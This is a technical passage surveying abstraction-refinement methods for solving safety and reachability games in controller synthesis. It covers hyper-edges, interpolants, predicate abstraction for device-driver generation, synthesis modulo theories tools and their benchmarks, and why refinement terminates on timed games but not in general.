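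In reachability games, where the controller has to reach a target, the algorithm instead splits undetermined groups next to the proven winning ones, so the proven winning set grows with each split. In Neis's example, the controller starts in state 1 and has to reach state 7, and the other states form the groups {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. The group {5, 6} is proven winning before any split. The opponent moves in states 2, 3 and 4, and can avoid the proven winning groups from 2 and 4 but not from 3. Splitting off state 3 is enough to prove that the controller wins from state 1.

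Other programs make different splits. One synthesis tool in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) also works on the border of the proven winning set. It describes the candidate states there with a formula, extracts a condition that covers many of them, and refines the abstraction until it can express that condition. The method in *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) builds a pessimistic and an optimistic model and divides regions whose verdict is "maybe" into a chosen number of parts.

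### Why the tank needs no split

The counterexample-guided loop had to split the nine-level tank's single safe group, but the three-valued algorithm proves the group winning without a split. At every level, at least one valve setting keeps the tank safe, so cpre({1, …, 9}) contains all nine levels and the group is in M after one pass.

The abstract game requires one action for the whole group, whereas the exact cpre allows a different action at each level, so the safe action may be "open" at level 1 and "closed" at level 9. A proof from the exact cpre therefore does not provide an action for the group, and the controller must read the actual level to find a safe one.

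De Alfaro and colleagues explain a similar loss of precision in terms of transitions between groups of states. They call a transition a may transition if at least one state in the first group has the move, and a must transition if every state there has it. In their example, state s₁ leads to s₃ and s₂ leads to s₄. If s₁ and s₂ form one group while s₃ and s₄ are in different groups, there is no must transition from {s₁, s₂} to either target group, because each is reachable from only one of the two states. The abstraction then contains no guaranteed move, although both states have one.

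The remedy is a hyper-edge, or hyper-transition, which is a must transition whose target is a set of groups. A group has a hyper-edge to a set U of groups if every state in the group has a transition into some group in U. In the example, {s₁, s₂} has a hyper-edge to the set containing {s₃} and {s₄}. A player who uses it cannot choose which of the two groups comes next, so they must be able to win from both.

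In the tank example, we divide each round into two moves. The controller first chooses a valve setting, which gives one of 18 pairs of level and setting, and the environment then changes the level. We group the pairs into "safe open" (seven pairs), "safe closed" (seven pairs) and "unsafe" (four pairs). There is no must transition from the group of nine levels to "safe open", because "open" is unsafe at levels 8 and 9, and none to "safe closed", because "closed" is unsafe at levels 1 and 2. There is a hyper-edge to the set of both groups, since every level has at least one safe setting. Every environment reply to a safe setting leads back to levels 1 to 9, so the controller wins.

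Hyper-edges alone would not be enough if the pairs were grouped only by setting. The group "open" would then include opening the valve at level 9, where the environment could cause an overflow. The exact cpre distinguishes safe pairs from unsafe ones without needing groups.

De Alfaro and colleagues prove that abstractions with hyper-edges are as precise as the chosen grouping allows. They also prove that if a safety property holds in a state of a game, even an infinite-state game, then it can be proved on some finite abstraction. For a safety game, three groups are enough: the winning states, the lost states that are still safe, and the bad states. Finding these groups amounts to solving the game, so the theorem guarantees that a suitable grouping exists but not that refinement will find it.

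Without hyper-edges, a split can destroy a result that the abstraction had already established. Shoham (2009), in *Abstraction-Refinement and Modularity in µ-Calculus Model Checking*, gives a program that starts with a positive number x and adds 1 if x is greater than 5 and 2 otherwise. A coarse abstraction has a must transition from "x is positive" before this step to "x is positive" after it. If both groups are split into odd and even numbers, the odd group has no must transition to either new group, because an odd x can give an even result (7 becomes 8) or an odd one (3 becomes 5). The same is true of the even group, so the finer abstraction can no longer prove that x is positive after the step. A hyper-edge to both groups restores the proof, and Shoham shows that with all hyper-edges included, splitting never loses a result.

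Including every hyper-edge can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible target sets grows exponentially with the number of groups. Only the smallest sets matter, since a player never gains from a larger one, but there may still be too many. Shoham therefore starts with a limited set of hyper-edges and adds more during refinement, partly by carrying over those from the previous round. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023), which covers games with several agents, defines must transitions between single groups.

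De Alfaro and Roy avoid storing edges by applying cpre to the concrete states in a set of groups. This preserves precision but requires reasoning about the concrete moves in every group, which Walker and Ryzhyk found too computationally demanding for large games. Walker and Ryzhyk instead compute approximations that take less computation and err on the safe side, and they improve these on demand. Their loop makes the approximated cpre more accurate without changing the groups, and splits a group only when no such improvement is left to make at the border. A poor approximation alone therefore does not cause a split.

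### Comparison with counterexample-guided refinement

Neis concludes that the three-valued algorithm never needs a finer abstraction than the counterexample-guided one to prove a property, whereas the counterexample-guided one can need a finer abstraction than the three-valued one. For any given grouping, if the controller wins the abstract game, each winning group has an action that is safe for all its states. All those states therefore lie in the cpre of the winning groups, so the three-valued algorithm proves the same groups winning. The tank example shows that it can also succeed where the abstract game fails. Neis attributes the difference to the use of edges between pairs of groups, which counterexample-guided methods choose over hyper-edges to save space.

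This advantage does not extend to proving that the controller loses. In the three-level tank, with plays starting at level 1 and the groups {1} and {2, 3}, Focus confirmed the controller's defeat without any split. The three-valued algorithm finds both groups undetermined and has to separate level 2 from level 3 before it can prove that all three levels are lost. It needs this split because it can only assign verdicts to whole groups, whereas Focus can track part of a group during its analysis.

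The methods also give different partial results when stopped early. The counterexample-guided loop answers one question about the initial states, and an unfinished run may have produced only a spurious defeat. The three-valued algorithm assigns every group one of the three verdicts in each round, and its proven wins and losses remain valid if the run stops. With exact cpre, later splits also preserve them, because the parts of a proven winning group are proven winning too.

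### Strategies that do not lose

The border rule can split a group even when the split doesn't matter for the initial states. In the car game grouped by speed, it might split the speed-3 group even though the only question is whether a car at speed 2 can stop. Grumberg, Lange and colleagues (2006), in *When Not Losing Is Better than Winning*, follow a play to choose which group to split. They developed the method for model checking, which they treat as a game between a player who tries to verify a formula and one who tries to refute it.

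In this game, a play can end in a tie. A player wins only by using must transitions throughout, because a transition that is only a may transition might not exist in the concrete system. A player's strategy is non-losing if every play that follows it ends in a win for that player or a tie. One player has a non-losing strategy exactly when the other has no winning strategy. In an undetermined state, neither player has a winning strategy, so both have a non-losing one.

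Solving two ordinary games without ties is enough to compute these strategies, so any existing solver for ordinary games can be used. One game removes the first player's moves that are only may transitions, and the other removes the second player's. A player's winning strategy in the game that restricts the opponent is a non-losing strategy in the original game.

If the initial state is undetermined, the algorithm runs the two non-losing strategies against each other and follows the resulting play until it reaches a state with an unknown label, a state that one player is known to win, or a state it has already visited. If the label is unknown, the algorithm refines that state, but this cannot happen in a safety game if no group mixes safe and bad states. In the other two cases the play favours one player, and it is a tie only because that player used a may transition. The algorithm splits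 a group where this happened, so that the transition becomes a must transition for some of its states and disappears for others.

In the car game with one initial group, the driver's non-losing strategy is to stay in the group of 40. The play returns to that group after one step, and staying safe forever favours the driver. The step is only a may transition because three states have no move back into the group, so the algorithm splits them off. In the next round it splits the state (2, 3) from the group of 37 for the same reason, so the method makes the same two splits as the border rule.

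The results differ when the states are grouped by speed. Suppose we ask whether the driver wins from the speed-2 group. The driver's non-losing move is to brake to speed 1, a proven winning group, so the search ends there. This move is only a may transition because of (0, 2), so the algorithm splits the speed-2 group and never visits speed 3. If we ask about the speed-3 group instead, the play can run through speed 2 to speed 1, using a may transition at each step. The algorithm can then split either the speed-3 or the speed-2 group, and Grumberg and colleagues leave the choice to heuristics. Choosing speed 2 first again saves a split.

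Grumberg and colleagues refine only where a tie is possible. When a group with a definite verdict is split, its parts keep that verdict, and the next round treats them as finished. Keeping the verdicts also prevents the loss in Shoham's example, where splitting removed a must transition that an earlier result depended on.

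## Predicates and interpolants for games with infinitely many states

The loops described so far can list the states in each group. Listing is impossible if the water level is a real number, because every group then has infinitely many states, and it is impractical even for a device with a few 32-bit registers. The program has to describe the groups with formulas instead, and it needs a way to find new formulas when it refines the groups.

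Predicate abstraction groups states using a finite list of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the state variables. Two states belong to the same group if they satisfy the same predicates. With n predicates there are at most 2^n groups, and often fewer, because some combinations are contradictory. For example, the predicates "level at most 2" and "level at least 8" give only three groups, since no level satisfies both.

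Formulas also describe the game itself. Suppose the tank is safe while its level x satisfies 0 < x < 10, and the environment picks any real number d from 1 to 2. The next level is x + d after "open" and x − d after "closed". From a safe level, "open" is safe if x + d < 10 for every d. A solver can eliminate the quantifier "for every d" by finding an equivalent condition without d, here x < 8. Similarly, "closed" is safe if x > 2. Every safe level satisfies at least one of these conditions, so cpre of the safe set contains all safe levels.

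On larger games, computing cpre for groups is the bottleneck. A graph of transitions between pairs of groups is too imprecise for a game, so de Alfaro and colleagues added hyper-edges. The program therefore has to apply cpre to a set of groups that changes with every pass of the fixed point. Each time, it must find the groups in which some action works against every reply, which requires reasoning over all concrete states and moves. With 30 predicates there can be about a billion groups.

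### Turning a failed defeat into a predicate

Grouping all safe levels of the real-valued tank together leads to an abstract defeat. As in the whole-number tank, this defeat is spurious, because overflow requires a level of at least 8 and running dry requires a level of at most 2.

An interpolant turns this contradiction into a predicate. An interpolant of two contradictory formulas is a formula that follows from one, contradicts the other, and uses only the variables they share. Here "level at most 4" is an interpolant because it follows from "level at most 2" and contradicts "level at least 8". Adding it as a predicate splits the tank's states into levels up to 4 and levels above 4. Opening the valve in the lower group leads to levels above 1 and up to 6, and closing it in the upper group leads to levels above 2 and below 9, so the controller wins this game with infinitely many states after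 one refinement.

Solvers can derive interpolants from the proof of the contradiction. Here overflow requires a rise d with x + d ≥ 10 and d ≤ 2, and running dry requires a drop e with x − e ≤ 0 and e ≤ 2. Adding all four inequalities gives the contradiction 10 ≤ 4. Adding only the two about running dry eliminates e and gives the interpolant x ≤ 2. Adding the two about overflow gives x ≥ 8, whose negation, x < 8, is another interpolant. Any threshold between these two also separates the conditions, and the controller wins with each of them. In other games, the choice of threshold can matter a great deal.

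With more than two actions, the environment's replies can be jointly contradictory even if every two of them are compatible. For three actions, let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the conditions under which the environment's reply to each action works. The solver first finds an interpolant I₁ that follows from A₁ and contradicts "A₂ and A₃". It then finds I₂, which follows from "I₁ and A₂" and contradicts A₃. If I₁ is false in a state, the reply to action 1 fails there. If I₁ is true and I₂ is false, the reply to action 2 fails. If I₂ is true, the reply to action 3 fails. The old counterstrategy therefore fails against the same action in every state of a new group, which the refinement loop needs to make progress. With k actions, k − 1 interpolants are enough.

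In a tree with several rounds, the conditions come from the sets that Focus computes at each node. If some states survive at a node, the loop splits them off first and computes interpolants for the rest. Games where the controller sees only part of the state need a more careful, localized form of interpolation.

A solver can only return interpolants that its language can express. For example, the formulas x = 2a and x = 2b + 1, with integer variables, contradict each other because x cannot be both even and odd, but no combination of inequalities on x separates the even numbers from the odd ones. The solver can return "x is even" only if its language includes divisibility.

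### Walker and Ryzhyk's algorithm

Walker and Ryzhyk developed their algorithm to generate device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. In the game, the driver is the controller and the device is the environment. The driver has to reach a target, so the algorithm refines the undetermined groups next to those already proven winning.

Their running example is a device with 32 bits of memory, in which the driver has to store a requested value. The game has four state variables: the memory content mem, a data register dat, the requested value req and a flag bsy. When bsy is false, the driver writes a value val of its choice into dat, and bsy becomes true. The device then copies dat into mem and resets bsy. The driver wins once mem equals req, so it only has to write req. Yet the three 32-bit values and the flag give the game 2^97 states.

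The algorithm uses three types of predicates. State predicates define the groups, and the initial ones are "req = mem", from the target, and "bsy = false", from the rule about whose turn it is. The algorithm finds how a state predicate changes in a move by substituting the update rules into it. The device copies dat into mem, so "req = mem" is true after the device's move exactly when "req = dat" was true before. The condition "req = dat" is an untracked predicate, which depends on the current state and affects the next step but does not define groups. Its value after a driver's move depends on whether "val = req", which is a label predicate because it involves the action (Walker and Ryzhyk call actions "labels"). The label predicates divide the driver's 2^32 possible writes into a few abstract actions.

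The substitution takes little time because it only rewrites formulas. It produces a Boolean formula for the next value of each state predicate, and a program can compute with these formulas without using the concrete game. But the formulas don't determine the values of the untracked predicates or whether an abstract action is available in a given state. For example, if the label predicates are "val = req" and "val = 5", the abstract action that satisfies both is available only if the requested value is 5.

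A combination of a group, values of the untracked predicates and an abstract action is may-consistent if the action is available in at least one matching concrete state, and must-consistent if it is available in all of them. Checking both properties for every combination would take too long, so the algorithm keeps approximations of the two relations. It starts by treating every combination as may-consistent and none as must-consistent.

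These approximations give a lower and an upper bound on cpre. For the lower bound, the environment chooses the values of the untracked predicates and may use every action not yet excluded, while the driver may use only actions known to be must-consistent. For the upper bound, the driver chooses these values and may use every action not yet excluded, while the environment may use only actions known to be must-consistent. The lower bound yields groups that are proven winning, and the upper bound yields all groups that might be winning. Both results are correct even while the relations are incomplete.

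If these bounds do not decide the initial states, the algorithm examines the border, the groups that might reach the proven winning set in one move but have no proof yet. It first tries to improve cpre without adding any groups. It picks a combination that is may-consistent but not must-consistent and uses a solver to check whether any concrete state and action match it.

If nothing matches, the algorithm removes the combination. The solver also returns a small set of conditions that cannot all be true, such as "req is not 5", "val = req" and "val = 5". The algorithm removes every combination that contains all three, whatever the values of the other predicates.

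If something matches, the algorithm eliminates the action variables to compute exactly where the abstract action is available. For example, "there is a val with val = req and val = 5" becomes "req = 5". The algorithm adds this as a new untracked predicate, which leaves the number of groups unchanged, and records that the action is must-consistent wherever the predicate is true.

When no such improvement is left, each part of a border group with fixed values of the untracked predicates either certainly has a winning move into the proven winning set or certainly has none. The algorithm adds groups only at this point. It looks for a short list of predicate values that guarantees a winning move, since a short list covers many states at once, and promotes the untracked predicates on this list to state predicates. The next round then proves at least one new group winning.

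On the memory device, the target is proven winning at the start. The group where the device is about to copy and req is not yet in mem lies on the border, and its outcome depends on the untracked predicate "req = dat". The algorithm promotes this predicate, and the states where the device is about to copy the right value become proven winning. Now the groups where it is the driver's turn lie on the border. The driver could win by choosing val = req, so the algorithm checks where such a val exists. One exists in every state, so these groups become proven winning without another predicate. If the device is about to copy a wrong value, the driver gets its turn afterwards and can still win. Three state predicates and one label predicate are enough to solve this game, which has 2^97 states.

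### Results on device drivers

Walker and Ryzhyk built the algorithm into Termite, a toolkit that generates drivers in C, and tried it on eight real devices. They modelled each device and the service its driver must provide.

| Device | Bits of concrete state | State predicates at the end | Rounds that improved cpre | Rounds that added groups | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDE hard disk | 952 | 31 | 11 | 18 | 71 |
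| Real-time clock | 624 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 74 |
| UART serial controller 1 | 335 | 33 | 42 | 18 | 309 |
| UART serial controller 2 | 896 | 58 | 4 | 50 | 603 |
| I2C bus controller 1 | 458 | 24 | 12 | 15 | 39 |
| I2C bus controller 2 | 222 | 24 | 4 | 17 | 43 |
| SPI bus controller | 644 | 31 | 6 | 26 | 14 |
| Webcam | 75,908 | 30 | 22 | 25 | 190 |

The running time depends little on the number of bits. The webcam has more than 200 times as much state as the first UART controller, but its driver took less time. The second UART controller took longest and needed the most state predicates.

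Walker and Ryzhyk also ran the original algorithm of de Alfaro and Roy, which uses variable abstraction, keeping the exact values of some variables and ignoring the others. Variable abstraction has to track all 64 bits of both req and dat to know whether they are equal in the memory device, while predicate abstraction needs one yes-or-no value. Variable abstraction did not finish within two hours on any of the eight devices. On two simplified models, with 46 and 64 bits of state, it took 865 and 1,151 seconds, while predicate abstraction took 1 and 10 seconds.

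These results are strong evidence that the method can find winning strategies in very large games. They provide little evidence about games that the controller loses, because a winning driver existed for all eight devices. The games are also finite, since every variable has a fixed number of bits.

### Specifications with numbers

Termite needs a handwritten model of the game. Reactive synthesis instead starts from a specification in temporal logic and tries to construct a program that satisfies it whatever inputs the environment sends. A specification is realizable if such a program exists. Mature solvers such as Strix handle only Boolean variables. Reactive synthesis modulo theories also allows conditions such as "x < 10", interpreted in a theory like integer arithmetic.

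Several methods replace each arithmetic condition with a Boolean variable and pass the result to an existing solver. Because this drops the arithmetic relations between conditions, the solver may treat "x < 2" and "x > 5" as true at the same time. The methods differ in how they restore these relations.

*Reactive Synthesis modulo Theories using Abstraction Refinement* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2022) uses temporal stream logic, in which a program has memory cells and chooses how to update them from a fixed list. The abstraction lets the environment set the truth value of every condition on the cells. The controller still chooses the updates, but the abstraction ignores their effects. If the controller wins, its strategy is correct. If it loses, the solver returns a counterstrategy, and the method checks whether actual numbers can produce the truth values in it. If they can, no correct program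 exists. Otherwise, the method adds assumptions that exclude the inconsistency, with new predicates where necessary, and calls the solver again.

On the tank, the environment would at first win by declaring the level unsafe after any update. Two assumptions are enough to prevent this: opening the valve at a safe level of at most 4 leads to a safe level, and so does closing it at a safe level above 4. With these assumptions, the solver finds a controller without doing any arithmetic. They correspond to the two groups that the interpolant "level at most 4" created. The synthesis problem for this logic is undecidable, so the loop is not guaranteed to end.

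### Computing all possible reactions in advance

Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, add all the missing facts before they call the solver. In their example, the environment chooses a number x in each step and the controller answers with a number y. There are two requirements:

- If x < 2, then y > 1 in the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y < x in the same step.

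With integers, the environment wins by playing 0 and then 2, because y would have to be greater than 1 and less than 2. With real numbers, the controller wins by always playing 1.5.

If "x < 2", "y > 1" and "y < x" become independent yes-or-no variables, the controller seems to win with integers too, by making the last two true in every step. Rodríguez and Sánchez therefore compute which combinations the controller can actually produce for each x. If x is 2, y can be greater than 1 or less than x, but not both. If x is 3 or more, both are possible. The environment never gains from giving the controller more options, so the method can ignore x ≥ 3, which leaves only x < 2 and x = 2 for integers. The method adds a formula that lists the possible combinations for each of these cases. The resulting specification is realizable exactly when the original one is, so the solver gives the right answer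 without a refinement loop.

The cases are hard to find. With n conditions there are 2^n combinations of truth values, and any set of these combinations might be what the controller can produce for some x. There are therefore 2^(2^n) candidate sets, or 256 for three conditions and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six. Rodríguez and Sánchez use two rules to skip most of them. If a partial description of a candidate is impossible, so is every candidate that extends it. If a candidate is possible, the method can skip all candidates that contain it, since they only give the controller more options.

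On a test with six conditions, the method needed 14,733 solver queries and about 400 seconds. The hardest group in the industrial examples had twelve conditions and took 6,571 seconds. The Boolean solver then needed less than seven seconds for each specification, so almost all the time went into building the abstraction.

The method works for all of linear temporal logic and for many theories, including integer and real arithmetic. But a specification cannot relate values from different steps, so it cannot express the tank's rule that the new level equals the old level plus or minus some amount.

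### Adding facts only when a strategy violates them

In *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez address both problems with a refinement loop. They first replace the conditions with independent variables, then call the solver and examine the winner's strategy move by move. A counterexample is a move that requires an impossible combination of conditions. If the environment made the move, the loop adds an assumption that forbids the combination. If the controller made it, the loop adds a condition on x under which the combination is possible.

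In the integer example, the controller at first wins by making "y > 1" and "y < x" true in every step. A solver eliminates y and finds that both can be true only if x is at least 3. The loop adds this fact, which replaces the search through 256 candidates. The environment can now win by playing a number below 2 and then 2. Both moves are possible, so the controller really does lose. If the environment's strategy had combined "x < 2" with "x ≥ 3", the loop would have ruled out that pair and continued.

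Rodríguez and colleagues arranged the industrial examples from the 2023 work into 25 tests. The new loop solved 24 of them in about a second and the largest, with 26 conditions, in two seconds. The older method ran for more than twelve hours on eight of the 25.

A second loop handles specifications that refer to previous values. It replaces each previous value with a new variable that the environment controls, then calls the first loop. Suppose the environment keeps x below 10, and the controller must keep the previous y greater than the current x. The controller wins by always setting y to 11. After the replacement, however, the environment can win by setting both x and the "previous y" to 9, whatever value the controller chose.

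The loop compares consecutive moves and finds that the environment's strategy works only if the previous y is below 10. It then adds a statement that is true in every play: if the previous y is below 10 in the next step, y is below 10 now. Rodríguez and colleagues call such a statement a reactive tautology. The controller can now play 11, and the environment can no longer act as if the controller had played 9.

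In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, the loop spent most of its effort finding the right tautologies. In one case it took 84 seconds on its own, but 2 seconds when they supplied the key tautologies by hand.

On a water tank with 16-bit levels, a direct translation to Boolean variables timed out once the tank's limits became large. The refinement loop took 1,926 seconds for a small tank but only 13 seconds for one 10,000 times larger, because wide limits leave the controller more room and a coarse strategy is enough. This may not hold for other systems.

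The loop also accepts more general requirements than temporal stream logic, in which a new value must come from a fixed list of updates. For example, it accepts the rule that a velocity may change by at most 30 per step, which allows a range of new values. This generality hurt performance on the 52 benchmarks from earlier work on temporal stream logic. Syntheos, the tool that implements both loops, solved 20 within 20 minutes. Raboniel, the tool of Maderbacher and Bloem, solved 17, including three elevator problems that no other tool solved. A configuration of tslmt2rpg, which translates the specification into a game over formulas and solves that game, solved the most, with 39. Syntheos solved three problems that no other tool solved, and a fourth that the others could not express.

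A specification may also have to hold for many sizes of the same system. In *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, Maderbacher and Bloem (2025) consider a robot that travels between two ends of a track in changing wind, and they want a single program that works for every track length. Their loop synthesizes programs for a few short tracks, generalizes them into one program with a candidate proof, and checks the proof for all lengths. If the check finds a counterexample, which is a length for which the proof fails, the loop adds that length to its examples and starts again.

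### Issy and the standing of current solvers

*Issy* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2025) presents a tool that solves the infinite game directly. The tool turns a specification into a game whose state sets are represented by formulas, and computes fixed points over these formulas. It does not replace arithmetic conditions with independent variables, so it has no spurious counterexamples to repair. During a run, it instead adds acceleration lemmas, which prove that a player can reach a target by repeating a strategy as often as necessary. These lemmas can replace infinitely many steps of the fixed-point computation.

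Issy accepts temporal formulas, games, or a mixture of both. In one example, a controller distributes work between two components. A game describes which transfers are possible and requires that neither component carries more than twice the load of the other. A temporal formula adds the requirement that both loads eventually reach zero and stay there if new work eventually stops arriving.

Issy can look for acceleration lemmas in two ways. The newer one measures the distance to the target and looks for strategies that reduce it. With this method, Issy solved 89 of 95 game benchmarks, compared with 62 for the older one. Across all the benchmarks, Issy with the newer method found 130 specifications realizable and wrote a C program for 106 of them. Heim and Dimitrova conclude that Issy mostly outperforms earlier tools, but the comparison favours it somewhat. They took its best time from four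 configurations, and Issy only had to decide whether a controller exists, whereas Azzopardi and colleagues' tool, sweap, also had to construct one.

In January 2026, Heim and Dimitrova published a broader comparison in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*, which extends Issy with a method that builds complicated acceleration lemmas from simple ones. They collected 239 benchmarks from the literature, translated them automatically into each tool's input format where possible, and allowed each run 20 minutes.

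| Tool | Benchmarks it could run on | Solved | Solved by no other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issy with modular acceleration | 239 | 195 | 13 |
| Issy | 239 | 191 | 3 |
| Issy without acceleration | 239 | 113 | 1 |
| MuVal (constraint solving) | 239 | 84 | 4 |
| Syntheos | 180 | 47 | 0 |
| sweap | 206 | 20 | 6 |

Much of Issy's lead comes from acceleration, since it solves 78 fewer benchmarks without it. The low figures for sweap and Syntheos are partly due to the translation. For example, sweap does not support inputs or outputs with an unlimited range, so the translation has to spread each number over several steps, and 127 of sweap's runs ended without a result. Heim and Dimitrova defend automatic translation because they found serious mistakes in hand-translated benchmarks. Sweap was the only tool to solve six of the problems, so a user with several solvers would still want to include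 it.

The 2025 comparison by Rodríguez and colleagues supports the same general order. They ran their own tool on benchmarks written in the logic that competing tools use, and it also ranked behind a solver that works on the game directly. Heim and Dimitrova attribute the strength of such solvers to the close link between solving the game and reasoning about numbers, whereas abstraction methods treat the Boolean solver as a black box and depend on finding the right predicates. They still want to add abstraction to Issy, because large formulas slow it down. Several of their new benchmarks remained unsolved by every tool, including Issy.

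The Boolean solvers inside the abstraction loops may also improve. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a large reasoning model, a language model trained to reason step by step, writes the controller in a hardware description language. A model checker then checks the controller and returns a counterexample if it is wrong. This method outperformed existing synthesis tools on the benchmarks of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, whose 1,586 specifications contain only Boolean variables. A loop such as that of Rodríguez and colleagues could use it in place of Strix.

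A shield should permit every safe action, so a single correct controller is not enough. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) uses the Boolean abstraction of Rodríguez and Sánchez, which turns a safety specification into a Boolean safety specification. A Boolean solver can then compute the whole winning set, and the shield can permit all values that keep the play inside it. In the example with x and y as real numbers, if the last x was below 2 and the current x is 3, the shield can permit every y between 1 and 3 and has to correct only the others.

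## When refinement ends and when it runs forever

Refinement always ends on finite games, and one refinement was enough for the real-valued tank. On other infinite games, the same loops keep splitting sets of states forever. Whether a loop stops depends on how many different sets it can produce.

### Region algebras

*Symbolic algorithms for infinite-state games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar, 2001) studies the termination of procedures that work on sets of states represented by constraints. For the three-valued algorithm, a sufficient condition for termination is Neis's finite region algebra, whose members are closed under union, intersection, complement and cpre.

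This is enough because, if the initial groups belong to the algebra, so does every group the algorithm creates. In each round, the algorithm splits an undetermined group into the states from which the environment can force the play out of P and the rest. The union of the groups in P is a member of the algebra. The environment can force the play out of this union exactly where the controller cannot force it to stay, so these states form the complement of a cpre, which is also a member. Both parts of the split group are therefore members, and the claim follows by induction.

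A finite algebra has smallest non-empty members, called atoms, and every member is a union of atoms. Since the groups are disjoint and non-empty, an algebra with m atoms allows at most m groups, so a loop that starts with k groups can make at most m − k splits. When no split is left, every group has a verdict. In a finite game, the sets of states form such an algebra, and its atoms are the single states.

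The counterexample-guided loop needs a slightly richer algebra because Focus and Shatter treat each action separately, whereas Cpre only checks whether some action works. For each action, the algebra must also contain the set of states that offer it and, for each member of the algebra, the set of states from which the action can lead into that member. Henzinger and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of equivalence relations on states with finitely many classes, which correspond to the algebra's atoms.

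The real-valued tank has a finite region algebra. Its level changes by any amount from 1 to 2 in each round and must stay between 0 and 10. Cutting the safe levels at the whole numbers gives nine points and ten open intervals, and "dry" and "overflow" bring the number of atoms to 21, if a tank that has failed stays failed. If the level is between 3 and 4 and the controller opens the valve, the environment can reach the interval from 4 to 5, the point 5 and the interval from 5 to 6, whatever the exact starting level. For every atom, the atom and the valve setting determine which atoms the environment can reach. A loop that starts with "safe", "dry" and "overflow" and cuts only at whole numbers therefore makes at most 18 splits.

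### Clocks and bounded rates

Timed games are the best-known infinite games with this property. They contain clocks, which are real-valued variables that all advance at the same speed and that a move can reset to zero. For example, a clock can enforce the rule that a valve must keep its setting for three seconds. In *The Element of Surprise in Timed Games* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003), both players simultaneously propose a delay and an action, and the player with the shorter delay moves.

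Let c be the largest whole number with which the rules compare a given clock. Two clock readings belong to the same clock region if

- every clock has the same whole-number part in both readings, or is above its c in both;
- the clocks that are not above their c have the same order of fractional parts in both;
- the same clocks among these show exact whole numbers.

The whole-number parts determine which conditions are true now, and the order of the fractional parts determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. If two clocks read 0.3 and 0.7, the second reaches 1 before the first does, as it would if they read 0.2 and 0.9. As time passes, two states in the same region therefore go through the same regions in the same order, with the same moves available, so cpre of a union of regions is also a union of regions.

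There are finitely many regions. A single clock has 2c + 2 possible positions: c + 1 whole numbers, c intervals between them, and "above c". For k clocks, an upper bound on the number of regions is the product of these counts, times k! for the possible orders of the fractional parts and 2^k for possible ties. Two clocks with c = 1 have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of positions. Only the combination with both clocks strictly between 0 and 1 splits further, into three regions, according to whether the first clock is behind, level with or ahead of the second. This gives 18 regions, compared with the bound of 128.

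The number of regions grows quickly with the constants. Two clocks with c = 1,000 have 6,008,004 regions, and each additional clock multiplies the total. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that iterating cpre on regions finds the winning states and that the problem is complete for exponential time, so no algorithm avoids this growth in all cases. A refinement loop can still do much better on a particular game, because it starts with a few groups and splits them towards single regions only where a verdict depends on it.

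In a timed game, a controller could also stay safe by proposing a delay of zero in every round, so that time never advances. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore let a player win a play in which time stands still only if that player proposed the shorter delay a finite number of times. The objective is then more than a safety condition and the fixed point is more complicated, but the computation uses the same finite set of regions and still ends.

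In a rectangular game, each variable changes at a rate that can take any value in a fixed interval, and the rules compare single variables with constants. The game is bounded if the variables stay within fixed ranges. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner (2008), in *Abstraction Refinement for Games with Incomplete Information*, name timed games and bounded rectangular games as infinite games on which their refinement loop stops, provided that the controller's observations can also be expressed in the algebra. The real-valued tank, with a controller that acts once per time unit, is a small example. Two such tanks have 21 × 21 = 441 atoms, because their levels change independently.

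The controller's fixed timing matters here because players who could change the rates at any moment could halve a value repeatedly. Suppose x falls at rate 2 until it reaches 0, while y rises from 0 at rate 1. Then y ends at half of x's starting value. Repeating this with the roles exchanged gives a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, so no finite set of intervals can keep track of the values. A variable between 0 and 1 can store any natural number n as 1/2^n, and halving it adds 1 to n.

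### Why no loop can always stop

No algorithm can solve every game whose variables can store arbitrary natural numbers. A two-counter machine is a program with two such variables. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter (or jumps to another line if that counter is zero), or halts. Two-counter machines can imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it halts.

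We can turn any of these machines into a safety game. A state consists of the current line and the two counter values. Its only action has one outcome, the machine's next step, and the states at a halting line are bad. The controller wins from the initial state exactly if the machine runs forever. A refinement loop that stopped with the right verdict on every such game would solve the halting problem, so no such loop exists, even though the players have no choices in these games. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* that games with infinitely many states are undecidable even if one player has only one possible action in every state.

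Proving that the controller wins is the difficult part. If the controller has finitely many actions, every lost state drops out of the sequence X₀, X₁, X₂, … after finitely many passes. A program that can compute each pass as a formula will therefore eventually detect any loss. It can prove a win only when the sequence stops changing, which may never happen.

Splitting the states into winning, lost but safe, and bad is always enough, but there may be no formulas that define these groups. In linear integer arithmetic, a solver can check whether a given formula includes the initial state, excludes the bad states and implies its own cpre. If such a formula existed for every machine that runs forever, one could decide whether a machine halts by running it and, in parallel, trying all formulas one after another, since one of the two searches would always end. The halting problem is undecidable,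 so for some games that the controller wins, no predicates of linear arithmetic will let a refinement loop prove that it wins.

### A simple game on which both loops diverge

Refinement can also run forever on a trivial game. The states are pairs (b, x), where b is 0 or 1 and x is a natural number. Neither player has a choice, and b never changes. In every round, x rises by 1 if b is 0 and falls by 1 if b is 1. The only bad state is (1, 0), and a play that reaches it stays there. The play starts at (0, 0), which is winning because b remains 0.

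This game has no finite region algebra that contains the bad state. From (1, 1) the play must enter (1, 0), from (1, 2) it must enter (1, 1), and so on, so each application of cpre produces a new set.

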